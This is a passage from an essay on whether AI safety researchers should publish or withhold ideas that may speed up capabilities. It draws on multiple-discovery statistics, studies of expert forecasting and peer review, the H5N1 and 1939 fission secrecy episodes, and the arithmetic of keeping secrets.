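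Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, counts H3 among the field's successes. He also rejects the argument from the bitter lesson, because insights about models need not lead to elaborate designs. His example is the study of how Transformers represent word order, which led to simpler methods that work on much longer texts. The short convolution is a similar case, since even Allen-Zhu's version adds less than 0.2 percent to a Transformer's parameters. Potts could not yet point to a success story in safety. In the best-documented case so far, capabilities research benefited, but it is hard to say what safety research gained.

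### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF probably had a larger effect, and people have argued about it for longer. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on it between 2017 and 2020. He expected the simplest workable approach to alignment to involve people rating what an AI system does and training it to do what they rate highly. He argued that somebody had to get the basic version working before researchers could study how it fails. He did not think that all RLHF research was good for safety, and he warned against treating progress on RLHF as progress on safety.

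On the harm, Christiano argued that RLHF had not mattered much commercially at first, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He expected it to matter more as models improved, but by then companies would have strong reasons to develop it themselves. He also thought that avoiding RLHF would create an overhang, in which people underestimate what their systems can do and later discover it all at once.

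His critics pointed to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic called ChatGPT by far the most successful AI product to date and thought it had plausibly led to $10 billion of investment. A guess in the same exchange put all AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. If both figures are right, ChatGPT accounted for 2 to 5 percent of a year's investment, or one to three weeks of spending. Its effect was larger if, as seems likely, it set off a race that raised spending in every later year. But less of that effect was due to RLHF if a chatbot trained some other way would have been nearly as popular.

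The effect of withholding RLHF would have depended largely on whether somebody else would have developed it. A participant in the same discussion was fairly sure somebody would have. John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3, so the participant thought he would probably have developed RLHF or something as good. The participant also thought that if the world had gone without RLHF, the most likely reason would have been that a cruder method worked just as well.

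That is a good argument against blaming Christiano for ChatGPT, but it also reduces the credit he can take. If OpenAI would have developed RLHF in 2021 or 2022 anyway, the early papers gave safety researchers only a few years' head start on studying it. That head start is worth little if the models are still too weak for the interesting experiments. The participant acknowledged a version of this problem, saying that most follow-up methods had not worked well on GPT-3.

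### How soon somebody else finds it

Sociologists have long collected cases in which two or more people made the same discovery independently. Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 of them in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). Robert Merton, who worked on the subject with Elinor Barber, examined 264. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and 17 had four. The most in any case was nine.

The time between independent discoveries of the same thing is useful to someone deciding whether to withhold an idea. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton reported that about a fifth of the multiple discoveries he studied fell within a single year, and another 18 percent within two. But in 34 percent of them, ten years or more separated the discoverers. So someone else would often find a withheld idea eventually, but that isn't much of a reason to publish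 it now, since it may take them years.

These lists leave out discoveries that only one person made, so a discoverer cannot use them to estimate the chance of a duplicate. Derek de Solla Price suggested a way to estimate it in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He pictured a thousand blindfolded men who each reach at random for one of a thousand apples. About 368 apples will go untouched, 368 will have one hand on them, 184 will have two, 61 three and 15 four. The last three numbers are close to Merton's 179, 51 and 17. If discovery works like this, about 368 of the thousand men have an apple to themselves, so the chance that someone else makes the same discovery is about 63 percent.

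The match may be partly luck, since Merton's 264 cases were not a complete survey. Warren Hagstrom's survey of scientists, *Competition in Science* (1974), gives some further support: about six in ten said that somebody else had published their result first at least once. Merton also pointed out that a discovery often appears to have been made by only one person because others working on it stopped once they saw the answer in print.

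In Price's model, a man's chance of being the only one to reach for his apple also depends heavily on crowding. It falls to 5 percent with three men to every apple and rises to 82 percent with one man to every five apples. An obvious way to make training cheaper is like the crowded case, and an odd theory about humanlike reasoning may well be like the uncrowded one, although Krueger expected to hear that somebody had already tried his.

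In some recent mathematics, more than one group seems to be close to the same result. Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026. The problem, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, had been open since the late 1970s. Withholding Anthropic's proof would have delayed the result by less than a day. One company may have hurried out a proof it already had, so we can't tell from the release dates when each found its proof.

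It was also a famous, precisely stated problem, and people knew it was worth solving. Krueger's idea had none of these features, and someone has to give an AI system a question before the system can answer it.

AI systems can suggest questions too, and there is some evidence that they suggest the same ones to everybody. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had a language model produce 4,000 research ideas on a topic, and only about 200 were not duplicates. An idea that came from a chatbot is therefore unlikely to stay secret for long, since other people are having similar conversations. In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same researchers had 43 experts carry out ideas from people and from AI, and the AI's ideas lost more of their appeal than the people's once tried. Both studies used models much weaker than today's, and neither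 measured how long an idea takes to reappear.

Faster testing may have the larger effect. If AI agents let a laboratory try twice as many ideas a month, it will reach an idea it already planned to test in about half the time, so withholding that idea delays it less. Faster testing does much less to shorten the delay for an idea that nobody else would think to test.

### What a delay is worth

If other people would start using an idea in T months anyway, withholding it delays its use by at most T months. This delays powerful AI by much less, because other progress continues without the idea.

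Suppose an idea would make capabilities research 1 percent faster, which would be a huge contribution from one person, and others would publish it in 12 months if you didn't (T = 12). Publishing it now would move the field ahead by 1 percent of 12 months, or a little under four days. At Christiano's exchange rate of ten to one, that is as bad as losing 1.2 months of safety progress.

Suppose the same idea would make alignment research 5 percent faster. Withholding it for twelve months loses 5 percent of twelve months, or 0.6 months of safety progress. That is half the harm from publishing, so the discoverer should withhold it.

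This verdict doesn't depend on T. Whether others would find the idea in two months or ten years, both sides of the comparison change in proportion, so it still favours withholding by two to one. If someone else will find the idea soon, the decision matters less, but that doesn't by itself favour publishing.

Withholding an idea does matter if a company and outside safety researchers would otherwise get it at different times. Suppose a company would find the idea after 6 months and keep it secret, so that safety researchers elsewhere would have to wait 24 months. Publishing would then do harm equal to 0.6 months of safety progress, while withholding would lose 1.2 months, so the discoverer should publish. This situation has become more common because companies have published less in recent years. If the discoverer knows safety researchers who could use the idea, showing it to them privately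 would avoid most of the loss and some of the harm.

Some ideas give a single jump instead of a steady gain. Suppose, for illustration, that AI methods become twice as efficient every year. A trick that cuts the cost of training by 30 percent, about the saving that Allen-Zhu measured, is then worth roughly six months of ordinary progress. Let T be fifteen months, the gap between Primer and H3. If the discoverer keeps quiet, then for those fifteen months the field is six months behind where it would otherwise be, after which it catches up all at once. Silence therefore delays a dangerous AI system only if the system would otherwise have arrived within the fifteen months, and then by six months at most.

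Withholding an idea of this kind does little to postpone powerful AI if someone else will rediscover the idea well before powerful AI arrives, but even a short silence could make a difference if powerful AI would come first. People who expect powerful AI very soon therefore have more reason to keep such a trick to themselves than people who expect it in twenty years, provided that nobody else is about to find the trick.

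### Rare harms

Almost none of the ideas that safety researchers have published have visibly affected capabilities. This is less reassuring if, as Hobbhahn and Chan noted, most of the harm comes from a few results.

If 199 out of every 200 ideas did 1 unit of good when published and the remaining one did 1,000 units of harm, each publication would do about 4 units of harm on average, so publishing everything would be a bad policy. Yet a group that published a hundred ideas would have a 61 percent chance of seeing no harm. It would need about 600 harmless releases in a row to be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 200 is harmful. These numbers are invented, and benefits could be just as concentrated in a few rare ideas. A long record of useless papers would then be equally poor evidence against publishing.

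The researcher who played down H3 in 2023 raised a similar objection to his own view. Evidence of an idea's value is also slow to arrive. In 2023 the short convolution looked like one more clever idea that would not survive at scale, and measuring its value took three years and some very expensive experiments.

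## Whether experts can tell what an idea will do

Showing an idea to an adviser risks spreading it, so the advice has to be worth that risk. In the voting model used for the unilateralist's curse, each person is assumed to be right 84 percent of the time. If each is right only half the time, a majority vote of five is no better than a coin toss. Researchers have now partly measured how well experts judge AI research.

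### How accurate an adviser has to be

Advice matters only if it could change what the discoverer does. Suppose a discoverer thinks an idea is equally likely to do good or harm, and considers publishing a harmful idea five times as bad as withholding a good one. They should publish only if the chance of harm is below one in six. If an adviser who is right 60 percent of the time thinks the idea is safe, the chance of harm falls from 50 percent to 40, which is still too high, so the discoverer should withhold the idea whatever this adviser thinks. The adviser would have to be right more than 83 percent of the time to change the decision.

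A discoverer who shares Nanda's view of first projects might put the chance of harm at 5 percent and publish by default. A warning from the same adviser raises it to about 7 percent, which is not enough to stop publication. To change this discoverer's decision, the adviser would have to be right about 80 percent of the time. If the two mistakes were equally bad, that figure would rise to more than 95 percent, although any adviser who is right more than half the time could sway the first discoverer. Pooling independent opinions helps a little. If five advisers are each right 60 percent of the time, their majority vote is right 68 percent of the time.

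These figures are illustrative, but they give a rough standard for judging the evidence on whether experts can tell if an idea will work, how good it is, and if it will help safety more than capabilities.

### Will it work?

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave experts descriptions of two methods for the same task and asked which had scored higher on a set of benchmarks. They took the methods from conference papers that had tested both, so they knew the answers. The experts were 25 researchers who work on language models, five for each of five topics, including alignment. About two-thirds had published on their topic. The experts spent an average of nine minutes on each pair.

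The majority vote of five experts was right on 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9 percent, where guessing would give 50. Wen and colleagues also picked the most accurate expert on each topic after seeing the results, which overstates the experts' accuracy, and those five people were right 60 percent of the time. The experts agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would produce. They sided with their own group's majority 75 percent of the time, and five people tossing coins would do so 69 percent of the time.

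With only 45 pairs, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so the experts may actually be somewhat better than chance. Wen and colleagues describe these pairs as a challenging subset, and both methods in each pair had been good enough to appear in a paper. Experts might find it easier to spot a hopeless idea. Still, an adviser who skims a stranger's email for nine minutes is in much the same position as these experts, and nothing here suggests that such an adviser would be right 80 percent of the time.

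Published results contain some information about which new methods will work, but the experts did not manage to use it. Wen and colleagues trained a language model on 6,000 earlier comparisons and gave it a tool for searching the literature. It was right on 64.4 percent of the experts' pairs and 77 percent of a larger set of 1,585. Without that training, the models of the time did no better than chance. The trained model was also right on 63.6 percent of 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models with similar training match or beat leading general-purpose ones.

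*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) describes an experiment in which 43 researchers carried out ideas that were not their own. The ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, and expert reviewers had already rated them from 1 to 10. The researchers received ideas at random within their preferred topics, spent an average of 103 hours on each, and wrote a short paper about it. Then 58 reviewers, who did not know whether a person or an AI had thought of the idea, rated the finished work.

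| Source of the ideas | Expected effectiveness | Effectiveness once tried | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (19 ideas) | 4.83 | 4.78 | 0.02 |
| AI (24 ideas) | 6.00 | 4.13 | 0.17 |

The reviewers were much too optimistic about the AI's ideas. They were almost exactly right about the human ideas on average, but could hardly tell which of them would do better than others. Predicting 4.8 for every human idea would have been at least as accurate.

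With only 19 ideas, the true correlation could be above 0.4. Reviewers also disagree about finished papers, which makes any real relationship harder to see. But their comments help explain the result. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that the method would work and rated how exciting that would be. One wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". Afterwards, nearly all reviewers discussed how well the method had worked, and they noticed missing comparisons and high running costs that earlier reviewers had overlooked.

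Experts do better when they can run experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set eight open-ended research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts, and recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem. Each attempt got 40 hours on one high-end graphics processor. The expert decided what to try, and an AI agent wrote the code and reported the result. The best human attempts far outperformed the deliberately weak baseline solutions, but the experts behind them had proposed an average of 49 experiments each. The strongest of these experts began by measuring how much the score varied when nothing changed, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that.

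Jaffe and Sherburn also gave 20 AI models the same problems. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best expert to reach the same score (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37). In a separate test, they asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier results from the same attempt. They measured each error relative to how much the scores had been changing. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61, and repeating the best score so far gave 0.56. Random variation in training makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models were roughly halfway between 0.61 and 0.21, so they missed much of what was predictable even with closely related results available. This test has no human score for comparison.

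These are reasons to prefer an adviser who can suggest a small experiment over one who offers a quick verdict. But a small experiment may miss an effect that appears only at scale, as happened with short convolutions, and a successful one gives other people a reason to use the idea.

### Is it good?

A researcher may also ask an adviser how important an idea is. Conference reviewers answer a similar question about finished papers, and NeurIPS, the machine learning conference, has twice tested whether repeating the review gives the same answer.

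In 2014 the programme chairs of the NeurIPS conference, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and rejected 101, and they disagreed about the other 43, or 26 percent. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) examined why reviewers score the same paper differently. They modelled each score as the sum of the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. After they removed general harshness, the shared part had a variance of 1.28 and the personal part 1.27, so about half of the remaining variation came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

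Cortes and Lawrence also counted the papers' citations seven years later. Among accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Among rejected papers, however, those with higher scores later received more citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones.

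The chairs of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the two committees disagreed on 23 percent of them. Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35 percent. About half of the accepted papers would again have changed if the review had been rerun. The committees agreed least about the top papers. One chose 29 papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

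Experts agree least about the most exceptional results, which matter most to a discoverer if a few such results cause most of the harm from publishing. An adviser who considers an idea worthless is more likely to be right than one who considers it a breakthrough. This is mildly reassuring, since most ideas are not breakthroughs and most advisers will not think they are.

Reviewers in 2021 could also flag a paper for ethical review, over matters such as privacy, discrimination or harmful applications. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other 22, with only three in common. Chance alone would have produced one or fewer, but when one committee flagged a paper, the other usually did not. Reviewers were unsure what to flag, so clearer instructions might have helped. If an adviser has no clear instructions, their failure to mention a danger is weak evidence that there isn't one.

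An outside reviewer, even a rather unreliable one, can still correct an author's optimism. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked authors to predict whether their papers would be accepted, the median author gave a probability of about 70 percent, but about 26 percent of papers were accepted. Co-authors ranking their joint papers also disagreed with each other about a third of the time, so vanity is not the only problem, and part of a paper's value depends on what the reader cares about.

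AI safety researchers have much the same difficulty judging proposals in their own field. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten researchers with six months to four years of experience rated 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers read each proposal, first alone and then in pairs that discussed their disagreements. At first, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time.

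Discussion alone did not improve overall agreement, which was 49 percent afterwards. But when a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion, as happened in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons, others agreed 68 percent of the time. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had also rated one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale, and estimated agreement on these was 77 percent. It seems sensible for a discoverer to ask how confident an adviser is, and to discount any judgment the adviser is not strongly confident in.

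Baig and colleagues also sorted the disagreements by cause. The most common cause, at 23 percent, was that researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In another 21 percent, they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. In 17 percent, one of them had misread the proposal. A discoverer can fix a misreading by explaining the idea again but can do little about the other two causes.

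### Which way does it cut?

None of these experiments tested whether an idea would help safety more than capabilities. There seems to be no study in which experts predicted this for unpublished results and somebody later checked the predictions. The closest work is a method for determining whether existing safety tests measure anything separate from capability.

*Safetywashing* (2024) applies the method to dozens of models. It first combines each model's scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, using the weights that capture as much as possible of the variation between models. It then checks whether models with higher capability scores also do better on a given safety test. Here is a small invented example with five models:

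| Model | General capability | Safety test A | Safety test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 2 | 35 | 42 | 62 |
| 3 | 50 | 41 | 41 |
| 4 | 65 | 60 | 58 |
| 5 | 80 | 75 | 47 |

A rank correlation compares the order of the models on two tests. It is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. For five models, it equals 1 − 6D/120, where D is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. On test A, only models 2 and 3 swap places, so D is 2 and the correlation with capability is 0.9. On test B, D is 26 and the correlation is −0.3.

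A company could raise its score on test A just by building a more capable model, and then present the higher score as progress on safety. The paper calls this safetywashing. It found that many safety tests in use resembled test A, and argued that safety research should aim at goals that can be measured separately from general capability.

An adviser could use this to question a discoverer's claim that an idea is for safety. If the only evidence is a better score on a test like test A, the idea may just be a capabilities advance. And if larger models will do better on test A anyway, there is less reason to take risks to raise the score now.

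But the correlation describes how existing models differ from one another, and a new method need not follow that pattern. Suppose a method raises model 3's score on test A from 41 to 55 and leaves its capability at 50. That method improves only safety, despite test A's correlation of 0.9 with capability. Another method might raise the same model's score on test B from 41 to 55 and its capability from 50 to 65. This would be a large capabilities advance, even though the method's author could truthfully say that test B has no positive correlation with capability.

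To tell these methods apart, someone has to train the same model with and without each of them and compare the scores. This is a good experiment for a method that is ready to test, but it measures only what the method does to one model, not what other people do after reading about the method. The paper on induction heads described how existing models worked and changed none of their scores, so this experiment would have found no effect on capabilities. Nine months later, Fu and Dao had used the finding to design H3.

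An adviser in March 2022 could have foreseen that only by knowing that a few people were trying to repair state space models, that they lacked a good test, and that this paper would supply one. A specialist in state space models might have guessed this, but a worried author would have been more likely to ask a safety specialist, who probably would not have.

### The bird flu papers

Biologists have more experience advising on dangerous results, and the best-known case shows how quickly such advice can change. By 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. The groups wanted to learn how the natural virus might become more dangerous to humans.

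Both papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that could be misused. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals remove key details. CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that the board cited the dangers of bioterrorism and accidental release. Under this plan, only selected scientists would have received the full information, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*.

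In February 2012 a panel convened by the World Health Organization came to the opposite conclusion and supported full publication, according to MDedge, a medical news service. The American board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of both papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further scientific review and revision.

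Less than four months had passed. The NIH, the US health research agency that funded both studies, listed what the board had considered in March: clearer manuscripts, the views of additional influenza experts, unpublished data on how the disease was spreading, and security information. It said the board now saw a direct use for the results in ongoing influenza research.

The board had good reason to change its recommendation, because it was judging different manuscripts with more information. The reversal does not prove that the first recommendation was wrong, but it suggests that the recommendation depended heavily on how clearly the manuscripts were written and on who was in the room. The board could draw on finished experiments, full manuscripts and security information. An adviser reading about an untested AI idea has none of these, and should expect to be at least as likely to change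 their mind.

The 18 voters split over Fouchier's paper even though they had all discussed the same evidence for two days. If Fouchier had consulted just one of them, chosen at random, he would have had a one in three chance of hearing that he should not publish. If he had consulted three, there would still have been a one in four chance that most were against it. On Kawaoka's paper, every member would have given the same answer. A discoverer who consults a single adviser cannot tell whether other experts would agree.

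### Has it been tried?

Krueger expected to hear that somebody had already tried his idea. Whether an idea has been tried is the question an adviser can best answer, because it is about the past. A specialist may remember a paper, or a failed attempt that nobody wrote up, and the discoverer can check a reference without trusting anyone's judgement.

Specialists sometimes miss earlier work. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, some disagreements arose because one committee knew of closely related earlier work and the other did not. Baig and colleagues traced 9 percent of their disagreements to the same cause. A specialist's statement that they have never seen an idea is therefore much weaker evidence about whether it is new than an earlier paper that describes it.

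Suppose that 80 percent of ideas like Krueger's have been tried before, and that a specialist recognises 70 percent of those. If the specialist does not recognise an idea, there is still a 55 percent chance that somebody has tried it. If a second specialist, who has read different work, does not recognise it either, the chance falls to 26 percent. These figures are guesses, but they show why nobody should conclude that an idea is new just because one expert does not recognise it.

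An adviser who knows of an earlier attempt at an idea can often say why it failed, and can suggest a test to show whether the new version avoids the problem. Advisers are also fairly good at finding obvious mistakes. They are much less reliable at predicting whether a sound but untested idea will beat the alternatives, and there is almost no evidence that they can foresee what other people will build on it.

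When advisers do answer that last question, they probably rely mostly on their general view of AI research. Leake would expect nearly any idea to help capabilities more, while Greenblatt would expect the harm from publishing to be small. Both have explained their reasons publicly, so a discoverer can learn, without sharing the idea, what either would probably advise.

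## Whether asking spreads the idea

A discoverer who wants advice about a particular idea has to tell someone at least part of it, and that person may pass it on. The number of people it is sensible to ask depends on how often advisers do this.

### The arithmetic of a shared secret

Conjecture justified its secrecy policy with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 99 percent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 0.99³⁰, or 74 percent. At 95 percent each, it is 21 percent, and at 90 percent, 4 percent. Conjecture concluded that anything it told the whole company would leak.

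A discoverer who asks three people who are each 95 percent likely to keep quiet has an 86 percent chance that all of them do, which leaves a substantial 14 percent chance of a leak. In the voting model used for the unilateralist's curse, a person who decides alone wrongly releases a result worth −1 about 16 percent of the time. Advisers reduce that risk but add the risk of a leak. The table gives the chance that the harmful result gets out by mistaken release or by leak if the discoverer and the advisers average their independent estimates.

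| Number of advisers | Each keeps quiet 99% of the time | 95% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| One | 9% | 12% | 17% |
| Two | 6% | 14% | 22% |
| Three | 5% | 16% | 29% |
| Five | 6% | 23% | 41% |

If advisers are 95 percent reliable, asking one is best, and asking three is no safer than asking nobody. At 99 percent, asking three is worthwhile. At 90 percent, a discoverer who cares only about preventing a harmful release should not ask anyone.

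The table makes asking look worse than it is in two ways. It counts a remark to one friend as publication, and it leaves out good results, which a discoverer with three advisers would withhold by mistake 2 percent of the time instead of 16. But it also assumes that advisers judge as well as the model's imaginary people, and the experiments with AI researchers suggest that many would do worse.

Conjecture's percentages are illustrative, and multiplying them assumes that each person's discretion is independent of everyone else's, but colleagues tend to share habits. Suppose half of all companies have careful staff, who each keep a secret 99 percent of the time, and the other half have careless staff, who each keep one 81 percent of the time. The average employee keeps a secret 90 percent of the time, yet 37 percent of these companies would keep a secret among 30 people, compared with 4 percent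 in Conjecture's calculation. So once a discoverer has found one discreet adviser, that person's close colleagues are probably safer to consult than strangers, though they are also more likely to share the adviser's mistakes about the idea.

An adviser who is unsure may also ask a colleague in confidence, for the same good reasons the discoverer had. If three advisers each ask one colleague, six people besides the discoverer know, and the chance that all of them keep quiet falls from 86 percent to 74 percent. The discoverer may never learn that the colleagues were told.

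The calculation also doesn't specify how long the idea must stay secret. Conjecture noted that a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years. If each adviser has a 95 percent chance of keeping quiet each year, three advisers have only a 21 percent chance of keeping an idea secret for ten years, the same as thirty people for one year. Over fifteen months, the gap between *Primer* and H3, the three advisers' chance is about 82 percent. An idea needs to stay secret only briefly if others will soon find it or if powerful AI arrives soon.

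### How an idea gets out

An adviser may disclose the idea deliberately. Conjecture relied on dismissal and reputation to prevent this, since alignment is a small field and people would remember who broke a promise. These deter someone who knows they are doing wrong, but are less effective against an adviser who sincerely thinks the idea is harmless and that other people need it. If a discoverer consults three people, three more people could release the idea. If all four followed their own judgement, at least one would release a result worth −1 half the time, so an adviser who agrees to give an opinion also has to agree not to act on it alone.

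Conjecture expected some leaks to be mistakes, because few people have practice keeping much of their working life private. A respondent to Kosoy described how such mistakes helped Howard Morland, an activist who set out in 1978 to expose the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb. Morland worked mostly from accessible sources, and the drawings that helped him most were in the *Encyclopedia Americana*. He also got former weapons scientists talking in interviews by asking questions such as "Do they still use sparkplugs?", even when he did not know what the term meant. The US Department of Energy went to court to stop a magazine from printing his article, but its case weakened when some of the supposedly secret data turned up in a students' encyclopedia. Many people took the attempted censorship as a sign that he was at least partly right.

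The respondent suspected that people in different parts of the government remembered different things as secret. Two advisers can also remember differently if the discoverer never tells them exactly which part of a conversation is confidential. A very short slip can be enough to give away a theoretical idea. The respondent had recently spent months reaching some new mathematical concepts, and thought that the right three sentences from a time traveller would have saved those months. Less precise hints might have saved no time, because there are so many wrong directions to try.

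Written records last longer than conversations. A shared document usually keeps its earlier versions, so a later reader may be able to recover a deleted paragraph. An email stays in the adviser's account after the adviser has forgotten it, and other people may gain access to that account. When a Conjecture project became secret, the company moved everything already written about it into a restricted folder. Conjecture's habit of sharing secrets orally would leave a lone discoverer with no proof of who had the idea first.

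An adviser can also create an attention hazard without revealing any details. A well-known researcher who suddenly asks colleagues about an obscure technique, or deletes an old post about it, gives them a reason to look into it. Conjecture wanted to hide even the number of its secret projects from outsiders. But it did not want its staff to lie, so employees who were asked directly were supposed to admit that they followed a policy of hiding some things and explain why. A lone discoverer has less reason to worry about drawing attention. Krueger told a forum that he had an idea he would not describe, and there is no sign that anyone went looking for it.

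### Advisers who later work on capabilities

An adviser may keep every promise and still end up using what they learned. Safety researchers complained about something like this in 2025, when three people from the research group Epoch AI founded Mechanize, a company that makes training data to help AI systems do human jobs. Epoch studies trends in AI and had received about $9 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk.

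One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the founders had damaged trust that the whole field depended on. Forecasting groups need staff with varied opinions, including people who think the risks are small. Others in the field will talk freely to such staff only if they trust them not to use what they hear to start a business that speeds up AI. The critic did not accuse the founders of using any particular secret.

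Matthew Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, responded to criticism of the company by arguing that faster AI would bring medical and economic benefits sooner to people alive today. He said he saw no predictable long-term harm large enough to outweigh those benefits. He also thought it unlikely that automating software engineering would set off a runaway acceleration in AI. This defends what Mechanize does, but it would not reassure someone who had spoken openly to a forecaster, assuming that both of them wanted AI to go slower.

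The critic wanted research groups to keep hiring people with different forecasts but to expect all of them to avoid certain conduct, possibly by contract. Another participant thought such contracts would probably be illegal, and that a social norm strong enough to replace them would drive away anyone who disagreed with the majority. The group's forecasts would then only reflect what it had believed when it was hiring.

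A discoverer faces the same choice on a smaller scale. An adviser who doubts that AI is dangerous can offer a more independent opinion than another worried safety researcher, but would see nothing wrong with building on the idea later. A promise not to publish would not prevent this, because a company can use an idea for years without publishing it. The adviser's current job is also a poor guide to what they will do later, since all three founders were working at a research group when people talked to them.

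### Nuclear fission, 1939 and 1940

Physicists tried to restrict a dangerous idea on the eve of the Second World War, and historians can trace who told whom through their letters and interviews. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) begins with the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who realised in 1933 that if a nuclear reaction released more particles than it used up, those particles could set off further reactions and release enormous energy. In 1935 he proposed sharing results in this area only with nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering. They also suspected that he had patented the idea for money.

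In January 1939 Szilard, now in New York, learned that other scientists had split uranium. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down an unlikely possibility and to Szilard meant assuming it was real and taking precautions.

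Around then, a secretary at Columbia mistakenly opened a telegram from Hans Halban, who worked with Frédéric Joliot in Paris. In it, Halban told a colleague that Joliot's experiments were secret. It is not clear which experiments Halban meant. The word "secret" was enough for Szilard to guess, correctly, that Joliot's team was working on fission.

Szilard wrote to Joliot on 2 February that fission might release neutrons, that this could lead to bombs, and that physicists might need to stop publishing. He would send a cable if they did. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own work on fission but didn't mention secrecy. The French team thought Szilard was acting on his own. When no cable came, they assumed he had dropped the plan, and in March they published the news that fission does release neutrons. Only Columbia was doing a similar experiment, but the French team thought laboratories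 everywhere were racing them to the result.

The Columbia group had found the same thing and sent its papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another refugee, Edward Teller, then persuaded Fermi to have the journal delay them. After the French paper appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission released, and whether a chain reaction was possible depended on that number.

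Szilard's friends now proposed a wider agreement. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but the journals would hold them back. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists and a group in Washington agreed. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep the important results from military experts, but he went along with the plan.

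Joliot's team refused because they valued open science, expected an atomic bomb to be many years away if it was possible at all, and needed to publish first to attract money for nuclear power. They did not believe that everybody would keep to a pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously if it had come from Fermi or Bohr. They also doubted that manuscripts passing between four countries would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. Smyth writes in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account, that they apparently also refused because one letter had gone to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

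Weart names more than a dozen people Szilard and his friends told or asked. The plan failed because one group openly declined to take part, not because anyone broke a confidence. Most of those people already knew the physics, so asking them revealed little except that some colleagues were worried. Telling an adviser about an entirely new idea reveals much more.

Publication continued for about another year. In February 1940 Szilard withheld a paper of his own, and in April an admiral at a meeting of the government's uranium committee suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, according to *Security Classification of Information*. The same month, the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control publication in all American scientific journals. According to Smyth, editors sent doubtful papers to the resulting Reference Committee, and physicists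 reviewed them. This plan needed only the editors to agree, rather than every laboratory as Szilard's had, and nearly all important American physics papers went through a single journal. AI research has no such central point of control, because anyone can post a paper or a forum essay in minutes.

### What the silence achieved

Weart lists several results that physicists kept out of print, some of which were more useful to keep secret than others. Between June 1939 and February 1940, groups in America, France, Germany and the Soviet Union all worked out that a reactor was possible with a suitable moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many. Keeping this idea quiet could not have delayed the Germans, because Werner Heisenberg had worked it out too.

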